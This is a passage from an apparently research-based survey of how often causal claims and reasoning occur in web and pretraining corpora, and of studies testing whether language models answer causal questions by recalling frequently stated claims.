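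The builders of the web-scale graphs mostly tried to filter out denials of causal claims. Heindorf and colleagues excluded sentences with words like "not" and "didn't", but this misses a sentence about people who are "skeptical that global warming is caused by human activity". When the filter works, it removes one side of a dispute. CauseNet and the Cause Effect Graph both contain the claim that vaccines cause autism, without recording that anyone denies it. The r/science graph includes a denial, and it also has 143 pairs of events that are linked in some titles and described as unconnected in others.

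This matters for the recall explanation because a language model trained on the web has seen both the claim about vaccines and many rebuttals of it. A graph of positive claims is therefore a poor guide to how the model would answer a disputed question from memory. Even the 4.3% may be too low, because Hagen, Allein and Potthast say their software does not yet handle statements that question the evidence for a causal link.

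### Causal wording in study abstracts

The largest count so far of causal claims in research papers comes from *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), by Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They classified 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which record a population at a single point in time and cannot establish causes. In 46.3% of the articles, the title or abstract used causal language about the study's own results.

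The rate rose from about 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the University of Pennsylvania's project page, *Narrative License*. Hand counts of old text may therefore understate the rate in a recent corpus, at least for academic writing.

The 46.3% comes from a search for terms linked to cross-sectional methods that excluded designs able to support causal conclusions, Silicon Canals reports, so it doesn't represent research in general. The share would presumably be higher among abstracts of experiments. The labels came from a classifier trained on the judgments of GPT-4o, which missed some causal language but rarely flagged any wrongly, so the team considers the figure a slight underestimate. By 2024 the share was 84% in business research, 67% in economics and 46% in sociology.

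These papers also show how much the results depend on whether researchers count articles or individual claims. Of the 69,580 articles the team had in full text, 81.8% contained at least one causal passage. But when the researchers compared individual claims in 100 articles with the corresponding claims in the abstracts, they classed only 26.8% of the claims as causal overreach.

Unjustified claims like these also end up in training text, so if the recall explanation is right, models should repeat them with more confidence than the evidence supports.

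Models also add causal wording of their own. The team rewrote 28 real abstracts in strictly associational language and had GPT-4.1 summarize them. According to Silicon Canals, 89.8% of its summaries contained causal claims, compared with 49.6% of those written by college-educated readers. But in a later test with five models, prompting them to be cautious reduced the average to 5%. Rephrasing web pages for pretraining, as DatologyAI did for Trinity Large, could therefore add causal claims that were not in the original pages.

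### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

A detector's raw count can be far from the truth even if the detector is fairly accurate. To correct it we need the detector's recall and also its specificity, which is the share of non-causal sentences that it correctly leaves alone. It flags sentences of two kinds, causal ones that it recognizes and non-causal ones that it mistakes for causal:

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

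Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

A detector with a recall of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.90 would flag 10% of the sentences in a text with no causal claims. If it flags 25% of sentences, the true share of causal sentences is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.89 − 0.10), or 19%. If it flags 12%, the true share is 0.02 / 0.79, or 2.5%, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

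The r/science detector's published scores imply that it flagged 18 of the 133 non-causal sentences in one test set, for a specificity of 0.86, and 30 of 155 in another, for a specificity of 0.81. If it flagged 25% of sentences, the true causal share would be 16% based on the recall and specificity from the first test, and 8% based on those from the second. The first set is a version of the second with some claims rewritten as denials.

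A flagged share of 12% would give a negative answer on either test, which means that the detector must behave differently on the new text than it did on the test sentences. Chance adds to the uncertainty, because 133 sentences pin down specificity only to within about six percentage points either way. (The formula does not apply directly to the total of 198,641 relations, since the later steps remove some false alarms and introduce misses of their own.)

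*PubMedCausal* offers a check on real data, because annotators had already labeled 13.15% of its passages as causal. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose language model, found 64% of the causal passages, but only 30% of the passages it flagged were causal. It therefore flagged about 28% of all passages, roughly twice the true share. PubMedBERT, a smaller model trained on biomedical text, flagged about 13.5%, close to the true share.

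PubMedBERT's total was nearly right partly by luck. It missed a quarter of the causal passages and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others, and in this collection the two errors nearly cancel out. With the same error rates, it would flag 6% of the passages in a text where 3% were causal, and 40% where half were. Raw comparisons between genres are therefore risky, because a detector that gives the right total for one kind of text can be wrong by a factor of two for another.

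When a kind of text is rare, the share of a detector's flags that are correct depends mostly on its specificity. A detector for reasoning traces might find 90% of them and wrongly flag one in a thousand other passages. If one passage in ten thousand is a genuine trace, about eleven of every twelve passages it flags will be false alarms.

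## Grading whole web documents for reasoning

Causal chains, consequence reasoning and reasoning traces usually run over several sentences, so software that checks one sentence at a time will miss them or break them up. Several teams have instead used language models to grade how much reasoning each web document contains, so that they could choose better text for pretraining. These grades cover reasoning of every kind, including legal argument and algebra, but they come closer than any count of causal sentences to measuring how much worked-out reasoning is in the training text.

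### A large model teaches a small one

A language model can grade documents if it has a rubric, which is a written description of each grade. Large models follow a rubric fairly well but are too slow to run on billions of pages. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, therefore used a large model to train a small one. They started with 101 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024, which contained 248.4 billion pages. After they removed duplicates, low-quality text and pages in other languages, 23.6 billion English documents remained, with 24 trillion tokens. The labelling then took four steps:

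1. The team wrote a rubric with twelve categories, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning.
2. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), labelled a random sample of 104.6 million documents.
3. The team trained a model with half a billion parameters to produce the same labels from the document alone, without the rubric.
4. The small model labelled all 23.6 billion documents.

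The small model is about 50 times as fast, partly because it answers in about 51 tokens instead of 791. Even so, the last step took 512 graphics processors about a week. Both models received only the beginning, a piece of the middle and the end of any document longer than 30,000 characters, to save time.

This method makes it possible to grade a whole corpus, but the small model also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model mistakes confident writing for reasoning, the small model will repeat that error across billions of labels.

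### Two scales for reasoning

Hojel and colleagues grade reasoning depth as follows:

| Grade | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| None | Facts, with no reasoning about them |
| Basic | Simple analysis with little explanation |
| Intermediate | Some logical steps that connect ideas |
| Advanced | Multi-step reasoning and thorough analysis |
| Exceptional | Proofs, original theories or long chains of thought |

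*PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes cause and effect in its criteria for grading reasoning. The five grades are none, minimal, basic, explanatory and analytical. A document with simple cause-and-effect relationships is basic, one that explains how or why something works is explanatory, and one that builds a multi-step argument is analytical.

The rubric also covers borderline cases. An article that connects two or three causal steps is explanatory. A troubleshooting log is analytical if its causal chain is explicit. An answer that shows no working is minimal, and a list of actions without reasons doesn't count as reasoning. By these rules, the note about the flooded cellar would be analytical because the homeowner tests and rejects two other explanations. The letter to the insurer, which gives only the blocked drain and its effects, would be explanatory.

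Under the rubric's rule of thumb, a document with at least five cue words such as "because", "therefore" or "suppose" per 1,000 tokens should be graded at least explanatory. In the *Wall Street Journal* treebank, explicit connectives mark only about two causes per 1,000 tokens, so most newspaper articles would have to qualify as explanatory in some other way.

Idahl and colleagues trained three small models on labels from several leading commercial and open models. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, has labelled more than three billion documents in English and other European languages.

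### A third of good web text

Hojel and colleagues' paper has no overall breakdown of the 23.6 billion documents by reasoning depth, although the labels are public and anyone with the storage could count them. Figures from Amazon allow an estimate for one part of the web. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, applied the same depth scale to the company's own web corpus and added a category for timeliness, meaning how soon a document goes out of date. They had already sorted the corpus into 200 buckets by quality. For buckets 191 to 199, just below the best, they give the percentage of tokens in documents of each grade:

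| Timeliness | Advanced | Intermediate | Basic | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly time-sensitive | 0.0 | 6.3 | 58.0 | 35.6 |
| Mostly time-sensitive | 1.4 | 23.8 | 57.9 | 16.9 |
| Balanced | 2.3 | 29.6 | 55.2 | 12.9 |
| Mostly evergreen | 17.1 | 23.0 | 49.8 | 9.8 |
| Completely evergreen | 5.6 | 26.8 | 54.3 | 13.2 |

News articles make up 85% of the highly time-sensitive text, which has by far the least reasoning. This affects how to interpret the hand-annotated counts of causal links, most of which come from newspapers, because a news report can contain many causal claims ("the storm closed two airports") without reasoning through any of them. Advanced reasoning is most common in mostly evergreen text, a quarter of which is academic writing.

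An overall figure requires the size of each row. Varshney and colleagues give token shares for three brackets: 11.7% for the two time-sensitive rows together, 55.6% for balanced and mostly evergreen text together, and 32.7% for completely evergreen text. They don't say how the first two brackets divide between their rows, but we can calculate the extremes. The share of tokens in documents with intermediate or advanced reasoning is lowest if the first bracket is all highly time-sensitive and the second is all balanced:

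0.117 × 6.3% + 0.556 × 31.9% + 0.327 × 32.4% ≈ 29%

It is highest if the first bracket is all mostly time-sensitive and the second is all mostly evergreen:

0.117 × 25.2% + 0.556 × 40.1% + 0.327 × 32.4% ≈ 36%

One of the team's filters raises the lower limit. It keeps documents that have at least intermediate reasoning and also require at least a high-school education, and it retains 33.5% of the text. The share with intermediate or advanced reasoning can't be smaller than that. (The retention figures appear to be shares of tokens too. Another filter keeps evergreen documents with at least intermediate reasoning and retains 10.6%, exactly what the table implies.)

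This limit also narrows the other ranges. The total can reach 33.5% only if nearly half or more of the middle bracket is mostly evergreen, and that row has the most advanced reasoning.

| Grade | Range from the weights alone | Range with the filter's limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–16% | 12–14% |
| Basic | 52–55% | 52–54% |
| Intermediate | 22–28% | 22–26% |
| Advanced | 3–12% | 7–12% |
| Intermediate or advanced | 29–36% | 33.5–36% |

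About a third of the tokens in this tier are in documents that connect ideas by logical steps. The share of tokens that are reasoning may be lower, because a long page with two reasoned paragraphs can get an intermediate grade, and then all its tokens count, including any author biography.

By the same weighting, tutorials make up an estimated 8–9% of the tier's tokens, and question-and-answer forums another 6–9%. Tutorials account for 19.6% of completely evergreen text but almost none of the highly time-sensitive text. The procedure explanation requires models to have read many demonstrations of how to do things. A trillion tokens of text like this would include at least 80 billion tokens of tutorials, counting every token in each tutorial.

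### The rest of the web, and PDFs

Buckets 191 to 199 are a small and favourable selection. Varshney and colleagues report that buckets 150 to 190 hold about five times as many tokens, which is consistent with buckets of roughly equal size. In that case, the nine buckets make up about 4.5% of the corpus. Even if the other buckets contained no reasoning, about 1.5% of the corpus (a third of 4.5%) would be in documents with intermediate or advanced grades, or 150 billion tokens out of ten trillion. The true share must be higher, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

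Developers don't train on an unfiltered crawl either. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that the filtering behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two well-known collections of English web text, removed about 90% of the data. They also argue that such strict filtering leaves too little text for long training runs, such as that of Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 15 trillion tokens. A large model's web text is therefore likely to be better than the average page but worse than Amazon's tier.

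Idahl and colleagues compared four collections of German text, including 496 million web pages from FineWeb-2 and 36 million documents from FinePDFs. The share of documents with analytical reasoning was about twelve times as high among the PDFs as among the web pages. That share can't exceed 100% for the PDFs, so it can't be much more than 8% for the web pages.

The web collection has a smaller share of analytical documents, but it is almost fourteen times as large as the PDF collection, so it contains slightly more of them in total. The PDFs may well contain more analytical text when measured in tokens, since reports and academic papers tend to be long. A developer can therefore greatly increase the amount of reasoning in a web corpus by adding relatively few PDFs.

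The FineWeb-2 pages may be fairly typical in their reasoning grades. Idahl and colleagues compared pages in six languages from that collection, and the reasoning grades varied less than the grades for commercial bias or information density.

### Training on the documents with more reasoning

If models learn to reason from reasoning in text, training them on documents with higher grades should help. Varshney and colleagues tested this by training many small models on different selections from their corpus. They measured each model's answer loss, a penalty that falls as the model gets better at predicting the correct answers to test questions. The tests covered mathematics (school-level word problems in GSM8K and harder problems in Minerva-Math), short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) and general knowledge (MMLU).

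In a first round, they selected text by one label at a time and trained models on 42.8 billion tokens. Models trained on documents without reasoning had very high losses on Minerva-Math and on programming. Models trained on documents with at least intermediate reasoning generally did better than those trained on unfiltered text, as did models trained on documents that explained or applied a procedure.

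However, training on documents labelled as analysing, evaluating or dealing with concepts consistently gave worse results than training on the unfiltered mix. This fits the procedure explanation well, since text that shows a method seems to have helped more than text that discusses ideas in the abstract. But the tests mostly measure the ability to apply a method, and different text might have helped more on a test of historical judgment.

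The team then filtered by combinations of labels. The best filter overall kept evergreen documents that had at least intermediate reasoning and required at least a high-school education, which made up 10.3% of the tier. The next table shows how this filter changed the loss in the largest training runs, on 56.6 billion tokens. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Test | Compared with the same tier unfiltered | Compared with the top bucket unfiltered |
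|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −6.2% | −2.5% |
| Minerva-Math | −18.0% | −10.9% |
| Programming (average) | −9.5% | −13.7% |
| MMLU | −2.0% | +3.8% |

The same filter helped even more with the poorer text in buckets 150 to 190. It reduced the loss by 18.1% on GSM8K, by 26.5% on Minerva-Math and by an average of 19.5% on programming. On programming, a model trained on this filtered text did better than one trained on the unfiltered top bucket.

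Because the filter has three conditions, its success doesn't show how much reasoning depth contributes. The 42.8-billion-token runs help to separate the effects. Selecting evergreen text alone reduced the Minerva-Math loss by 11.8%, and the full filter reduced it by 19.9%. Most of the further improvement probably comes from selecting for depth, because the education condition removes almost none of the evergreen documents with at least intermediate reasoning. Without that condition, the filter would keep 10.6% of the tier instead of 10.3%.

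Subject matter could still be a confounding factor, because documents with deeper reasoning may simply contain more mathematics and code, and reading more mathematics is an obvious way to get better at it. This effect can be large. Hojel and colleagues took a model trained on general web text and trained it on another 80 billion tokens. It solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems when those tokens were more general text, about 21% when they were mathematics pages selected for some reasoning and high technical correctness, and 22% when they were pages chosen by a specialized mathematics classifier. A fairer test of depth would compare documents on the same subjects with different grades.

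By contrast, on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, the best filter barely improved on the unfiltered tier and did worse than the top bucket. Two filters that required evergreen text about applying knowledge or following procedures made the MMLU loss more than 5% worse. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to strict filters removing many kinds of documents that contain facts about law, history and society. So the text that helps a model work through a problem is partly different from the text that supplies its facts, and the recall and procedure explanations could both be right, for different questions. None of the five tests focuses on causes, so the effect of a depth filter on causal questions is still unknown.

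### Searching the web for long reasoning traces

Some of today's models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, including mistakes, corrections and new attempts. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used such output to build a final training set of 1.2 million examples. They also used a classifier to look for similar text in DCLM-RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of pages from Common Crawl. The closest matches they examined did not resemble the models' reasoning.

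This supports the view that people rarely publish their thinking in that form, but it doesn't provide a rate. A search for text that resembles a model's output can also miss human reasoning in another style. In a forum thread, for instance, one person describes a fault, another suggests a cause, and the first reports that the suggestion didn't work. The thread records a diagnosis with its failed attempts, but it doesn't read like one person thinking aloud.

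Amazon's figures also suggest that such text is rare. The exceptional grade, which includes long chains of thought, has no column in the table of grades. The four grades that do appear add up to at least 99.7% in every row, so exceptional documents and unclassifiable ones can't account for much more than 0.3% of the tokens. That grade also includes proofs and original theories, so traces with abandoned attempts must be rarer still. (Researchers have counted backtracking and checking directly in mathematical corpora, in connection with training experiments.)

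### How far to trust the grades

The main evidence that the labels are right is that other models agree with them. Hojel and colleagues compared their small model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents. For reasoning depth, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87, higher than the 0.67 of the large model whose labels it was trained on. However, graders could give a document two labels, and one shared label counted as agreement, so "basic or intermediate" matched "basic or none". The small model agreed with the other two on 98% of documents under this rule, but chance alone would have produced 89%.

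The estimate of a third depends on the boundary between basic and intermediate grades, which this rule blurs. More than half of the tier's tokens are in documents graded basic. If a more lenient grader moved a tenth of those tokens up to intermediate, the share with intermediate or advanced reasoning would rise by about five percentage points.

Hojel and colleagues ran one check with people, in which six annotators labelled 1,150 documents for subject, type of page, education level and reasoning depth, with three people on each half.

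Average agreement (kappa) over the four categories ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and one of two strong models. Agreement between the two models was 0.81. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people.

That could mean the models are good graders. If people make random mistakes, each person will agree more with a consistent grader than with another person. But a consistent grader can still be wrong, and the two models may agree so closely because they learned to grade in similar ways. The averages also combine reasoning depth with subject and page type, which are probably easier to judge, so people may agree even less about depth than these figures suggest.

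Idahl and colleagues evaluated their models only by comparing the models' labels for 3,000 documents with those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their largest model scored 0.779 out of 1 across 17 properties. As they acknowledge, leading models also supplied the training labels, so an error common to such models would look like agreement.

Varshney and colleagues at Amazon built a fast classifier to label the whole corpus. It reads only the first 512 tokens, or about 5% of a document's content, which may make it less accurate. If the depth grades come from this classifier, a report that opens with a bare summary and gives its reasoning later could get too low a grade.

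A more basic problem is that the grades don't separate causal reasoning from other kinds. A page of algebra can get an advanced grade without mentioning a cause, and a medical leaflet with thirty causal claims can get the lowest grade if it never connects them. Algebra can't account for much of the reasoning on the web, since mathematics is only about 0.5% of the documents in Hojel and colleagues' corpus, but legal arguments, film reviews and product comparisons also proceed by steps, many of which aren't causal. Marking the causal links by hand in a few hundred documents of each grade would show how closely the grades match the amount of causal reasoning.

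Finally, language models may have written some of the reasoning. They readily produce orderly explanations full of "because" and "therefore", which score well on these rubrics, and people have published large amounts of such text since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Of the 101 snapshots in Hojel and colleagues' corpus, 89 date from 2022 or earlier, so humans probably wrote most of its text. Comparing the grades in those snapshots with those in the 12 later ones would show whether the amount of reasoning on the web has risen since 2022.

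## Whether models answer better when the text states the cause more often

If models answer causal questions from memory, they should do better on causes that their training text states often. Researchers can test this on the few models with public pretraining corpora by counting how often each causal claim occurs and comparing the counts with the models' answers.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument that models answer causal questions by recall, in *Causal Parrots*. They start from the theorem that observational data rarely determine what an action would do. They argue that models can get around this limit because their training text already contains the results of other people's causal reasoning. For example, a model can learn from Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature, which a scientist can infer from measurements.

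They illustrate this with chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, three fair coin flips determine both outcomes. Chocolate consumption is high if the wealth coin and a second coin land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the wealth coin and a third coin land heads. Each outcome has a probability of 1/4. If we observe high chocolate consumption, the wealth coin must have landed heads, so the probability of many laureates rises to 1/2. If we instead make a country eat more chocolate, the probability of many laureates stays at 1/4. Data on chocolate and prizes don't show which probability applies to a chocolate subsidy, but a text that describes the role of wealth does.

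Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and giving that fact as the answer minimized the training loss. But in their own example, the text supplies the causal graph, and the reader still has to work out that the probability stays at 1/4. Repetition would be enough only if some text also stated that answer.

To prove the conjecture, Zečević and colleagues would have to identify the process that put causal facts into the text, show that those facts are the answers with the lowest training penalty, and show that models give those answers. They considered the first two steps infeasible and tested only the third. GPT-3 and two other early models often got simple causal graphs wrong, so they called the models "weak" parrots. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", the three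 models scored between 20% and 50%, below the 75% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

GPT-4 answered all 20 questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues point out that its training data may have included the questions, because an earlier version of their paper was already public. If the training data didn't include them, GPT-4's score would be evidence of a learned method, because a question about A, B and C doesn't require any facts about the world.

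### The value of a recited fact

Even if models only recite causal claims, those claims can be useful. Most people learned from others that smoking causes lung cancer, and they can still act on it. Zečević and colleagues accept that models can give causal research a "head start". *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) cites several projects that combine models' causal claims with statistical methods.

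*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) objects that feeding such claims into a causal discovery algorithm undermines the algorithm's guarantees. If the algorithm has to accept a model's false claim that A causes B, no amount of data will correct the mistake. The harm depends on how often models are wrong. GPT-4o did best on most of the datasets that Feng and colleagues used, but its scores on one of them imply that it accepted about 16% of the claims that had cause and effect swapped. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but it is still safer to treat a recited claim as a hypothesis to test than as a fixed assumption.

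### Memorized test sets

A model can also score well on causal questions because the test was in its training text. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues checked for this with the Tübingen dataset, a standard collection of about a hundred cause-and-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature. They gave models the start of each row in the dataset's table and asked for the rest. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), a survey, GPT-3.5 reproduced 58% of the missing cells and 19% of the rows without error, and GPT-4 reproduced 61% and 25%.

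The dataset was therefore probably in the training text. The survey concludes that memorization has only a marginal influence on reasoning performance, partly because the number of questions the models answered correctly was far higher than the number of rows they could reproduce. But the models may still have recalled answers from other training text. For example, a model that can't complete the row on altitude and temperature may have been trained on an encyclopedia that states how the two are related.

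*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models have memorized popular test graphs from BNLearn, a public repository. One of its tests gave a perfect F1 score for all three small graphs tested, including one called Earthquake. Zečević and colleagues had asked GPT-4 about the same graph, in which two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone when a burglar alarm goes off. GPT-4 replied that it knew nothing about John or Mary. The results may differ because the models were different, but they also suggest that a model can memorize a graph and fail to use it when the question doesn't reveal the graph's source.

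Other test sets show fewer signs of memorization. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), models recalled the variable names of one well-known dataset, Sachs, much better than those of the other five. The causal discovery method in *DMCD* (2026) relies on written descriptions of the variables. Without the descriptions for a chemical plant, it no longer came close to the correct graph, so it had probably not memorized that graph. It could still have been recalling separate facts, such as that opening a valve increases the flow, since it would need the descriptions for that too.

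### Three ways to count a claim

Feng and colleagues tested the link with frequency directly, using two models with public corpora. OLMo-7b-Instruct learned from Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens, and BLOOM-7b1 from ROOTS, a multilingual collection. (OLMo-7b-Instruct also had further training after pretraining, so it isn't a base model.) They took their causal claims from three sources:

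- six published causal graphs, four of them on medical subjects and the others on Arctic sea ice and car insurance;
- 1,900 claims from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge;
- 814 claims from CauseNet, each with support from at least 100 web sources.

They searched Dolma in three ways. The first, which they call exact match, uses 21 wordings, such as "X causes Y", "Y is caused by X" and "X leads to Y", and allows a few extra words. (One of the 21, "X is impacted by Y", reverses the cause and effect.) The second looks for the cause, then a causal word, then the effect, all within about 32 words. The third finds passages that mention the cause before the effect and keeps those whose embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, is close enough to that of "X causes Y".

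The second method finds far more passages, but many of them don't make the claim being searched for. A search for "lung cancer causes smoking" returned a passage that lists smoking and family history as possible causes of lung cancer. The third method barely distinguishes cause from effect. The embeddings of "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" have a similarity of 0.99, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

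The next table shows how often correct claims occur in Dolma compared with incorrect ones. For ConceptNet and CauseNet, "incorrect" means the cause and effect are swapped.

| Source of claims | Correct, exact match | Incorrect, exact match | Ratio | Ratio, word window | Ratio, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 28,812 | 1,127 | 26 | 72 | 1.1 |
| ConceptNet | 41,407 | 3,410 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
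| CauseNet | 949,427 | 107,070 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Feng and colleagues report that, among exact matches in both corpora, correct claims outnumber incorrect ones by about 12 to 1 on average. That average gives the small set of causal graphs as much weight as the much larger CauseNet. Adding up all the exact matches gives a ratio of 9 to 1.

Neither figure shows how accurate the web is about causes. The CauseNet claims qualified partly because many web pages state them, which favours the direction people write most often. Some swapped claims are also true, since poverty can cause illness and illness can cause poverty. An exact match for "smoking causes lung cancer" would also include sentences that deny it, such as "There is no proof that smoking causes lung cancer."

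### How rare is a famous claim?

"Smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times in Dolma and its reverse 99 times, a ratio of 138 to 1. Even so, the correct claim is rare relative to the size of the corpus:

3 trillion ÷ 13,652 ≈ 220 million tokens per mention

On average, more than a thousand long books' worth of text separates one mention from the next. At five tokens each, the mentions make up about 0.000002% of the corpus. A random sample the size of the *Wall Street Journal* treebank would almost certainly contain none, even though the claim appears thousands of times in training.

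Most causal claims are much rarer than this one. The ConceptNet claims average 22 exact matches each (41,407 ÷ 1,900), or one for every 140 billion tokens. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models need at least 100 exact repetitions to memorize a text reliably. If a model has learned a typical ConceptNet claim, it probably did so from other wordings or by inference from related text.

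### Accuracy and frequency

For each pair, Feng and colleagues asked a model "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?", and took the majority of ten answers to each question. They then sorted the claims into groups by frequency and compared each group's average accuracy with its number of exact matches.

The table shows two kinds of correlation. Pearson's measures how closely the points fit a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how closely the groups' ranking by accuracy matches their ranking by frequency. Both range from −1 to 1.

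| Model and claims | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, causal graphs | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, ConceptNet | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| OLMo, CauseNet | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| BLOOM, causal graphs | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| BLOOM, ConceptNet | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM, CauseNet | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Feng and colleagues call these correlations strong, which is fair for most of the Spearman figures but not for most of the Pearson ones. A high Spearman figure with a low Pearson one could mean that extra mentions help less and less. But with three worked examples in the prompt, BLOOM answered only 50.4% of the ConceptNet questions and 50.9% of the CauseNet questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, so its correlations describe small differences around chance.

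### What the group averages hide

Averaging over groups makes a correlation look much stronger than it is for single claims. Suppose claims are sorted by frequency into five equally large groups, and accuracy rises evenly from 60% in the rarest group to 80% in the most common. The five averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with group number is 1. Across single questions, each answered correctly or not, the correlation between group number and correctness is only 0.15, so frequency explains about 2% of the variation in whether an answer is correct. Some of the reported coefficients appear to rest on only five groups, so one unusual group could change them a lot.

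The link between frequency and accuracy looks weaker when the two datasets are compared. CauseNet claims have an average of 1,166 exact matches in Dolma, about 50 times as many as ConceptNet claims. Yet OLMo's accuracy, averaged over prompts with zero to four examples, was only two percentage points higher on CauseNet (62%) than on ConceptNet (60%).

The datasets differ in other ways, however. ConceptNet contains phrases such as "soaking in a hotspring", which few people would put directly before "causes relaxation", so exact matching probably undercounts its claims more. The sentence "An hour in the hot spring and my shoulders finally loosened up" reports the same effect, but a search for the 21 wordings would miss it. Random misses would usually weaken a correlation, but if misses are more common for long or colloquial claims, they could distort it in either direction.

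Causal claims that are stated often also tend to be easier. People write often about smoking and lung cancer, so a model learns a lot about both, including that smoking usually comes years before the diagnosis. It could work out from that order which one is the cause, without remembering any sentence that states it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare claims whose causes and effects are equally common in the corpus but which differ in how often the corpus states the causal link.

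### Claims about invented things

Feng and colleagues avoided some of these problems with an experiment. They made up 100 causal claims about imaginary things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted them between the sentences of 100,000 documents from Dolma. Each claim appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. They then trained OLMo-7b-Instruct on the documents using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters.

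Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of mentions (Pearson correlation 0.97). Because the words were meaningless, the model could not have inferred the answers from prior knowledge, and the more frequent claims were not easier in any other way. This shows that repeating a causal claim can alone teach a model to give the right answer.

The experiment doesn't show that models answer questions about real causes in the same way, because models could answer questions about the invented words only by recalling the claims. The claims were also far more concentrated than in a normal corpus. When each of the 100 claims was mentioned 1,000 times, they added an average of one sentence to every document. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, even a claim with ten mentions appeared once every 10 million tokens, about 22 times as often as "smoking causes lung cancer" does in Dolma.

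### Reversed and negated claims

In two further versions, each correct claim appeared 1,000 times, and Feng and colleagues added up to 1,000 sentences that contradicted it. Some swapped cause and effect, and others denied the link, as in "X does not cause Y". The model's confidence in the correct claim, measured as the share of its answers that were "yes", fell as contradictions became more common, with correlations of −0.91 for swapped claims and −0.89 for denials.

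The pattern in real text was similar but less clear. For OLMo and ConceptNet, the Pearson correlation between confidence and the relative frequency of the swapped claim was −0.98, but the Spearman correlation was only −0.4. One extreme group probably accounts for most of the Pearson correlation. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people may write a claim both ways when the causal relationship is unclear or runs in both directions.

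Still, the experiment suggests that the many denials on the web could make a model less sure of the claims they reject, such as a link between vaccines and autism.

### The same claim in different circumstances

A frequency count gives one number for "rain causes flooding", but whether it causes a flood depends on how hard the rain falls and how well the streets drain. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o write scenarios that made a causal claim more or less likely to hold. Thirteen people assessed the scenarios, and their judgments agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

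For claims from the causal graphs, models answered "yes" at these rates:

| Model | No scenario | Favourable scenario | Unfavourable scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b-Instruct | 65% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 92% | 27% |

A system that only repeated the most common claim would give the same answer every time, so both models must be doing more than that, though not necessarily much more, because the answer is almost stated in some scenarios. For example, one question is whether soaking in a hot spring causes relaxation when the water is so hot that the bather feels uncomfortable.

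### Newer models and corpora

The published version of the paper, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2025), emphasizes the models' weaknesses more and concludes that they have limited ability to generalize to new or rare causal relations. That conclusion applies to small models from 2022 to 2024. Tests on unfamiliar problems and on events after the training cutoff are a better way to judge newer models.

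Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues had seven models classify sentences from medical abstracts as stating a direct cause, a hedged cause, a correlation or no relationship. About half the sentences came from the Pile, a public corpus that six of the models had trained on, either directly or through the model they were built from. The rest came from abstracts published too late for any of the models to have seen.

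For the models trained on the Pile, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between sentences they had and hadn't seen in training. This is weak evidence against recall, because those models scored between 17.5% and 25%, no better than guessing (25%), and familiar sentences won't help a model that can't do the task at all. The task also requires models to classify the kind of claim a sentence makes, and reading the sentence in training doesn't supply that label. A better test would have models judge whether the claim is true.

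For facts in general, the link with frequency is well supported. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an OLMo model after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it correctly. (Frequency also correlates with how models represent facts internally, both in an earlier OLMo, according to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), and less strongly in OLMo 3, according to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026).)

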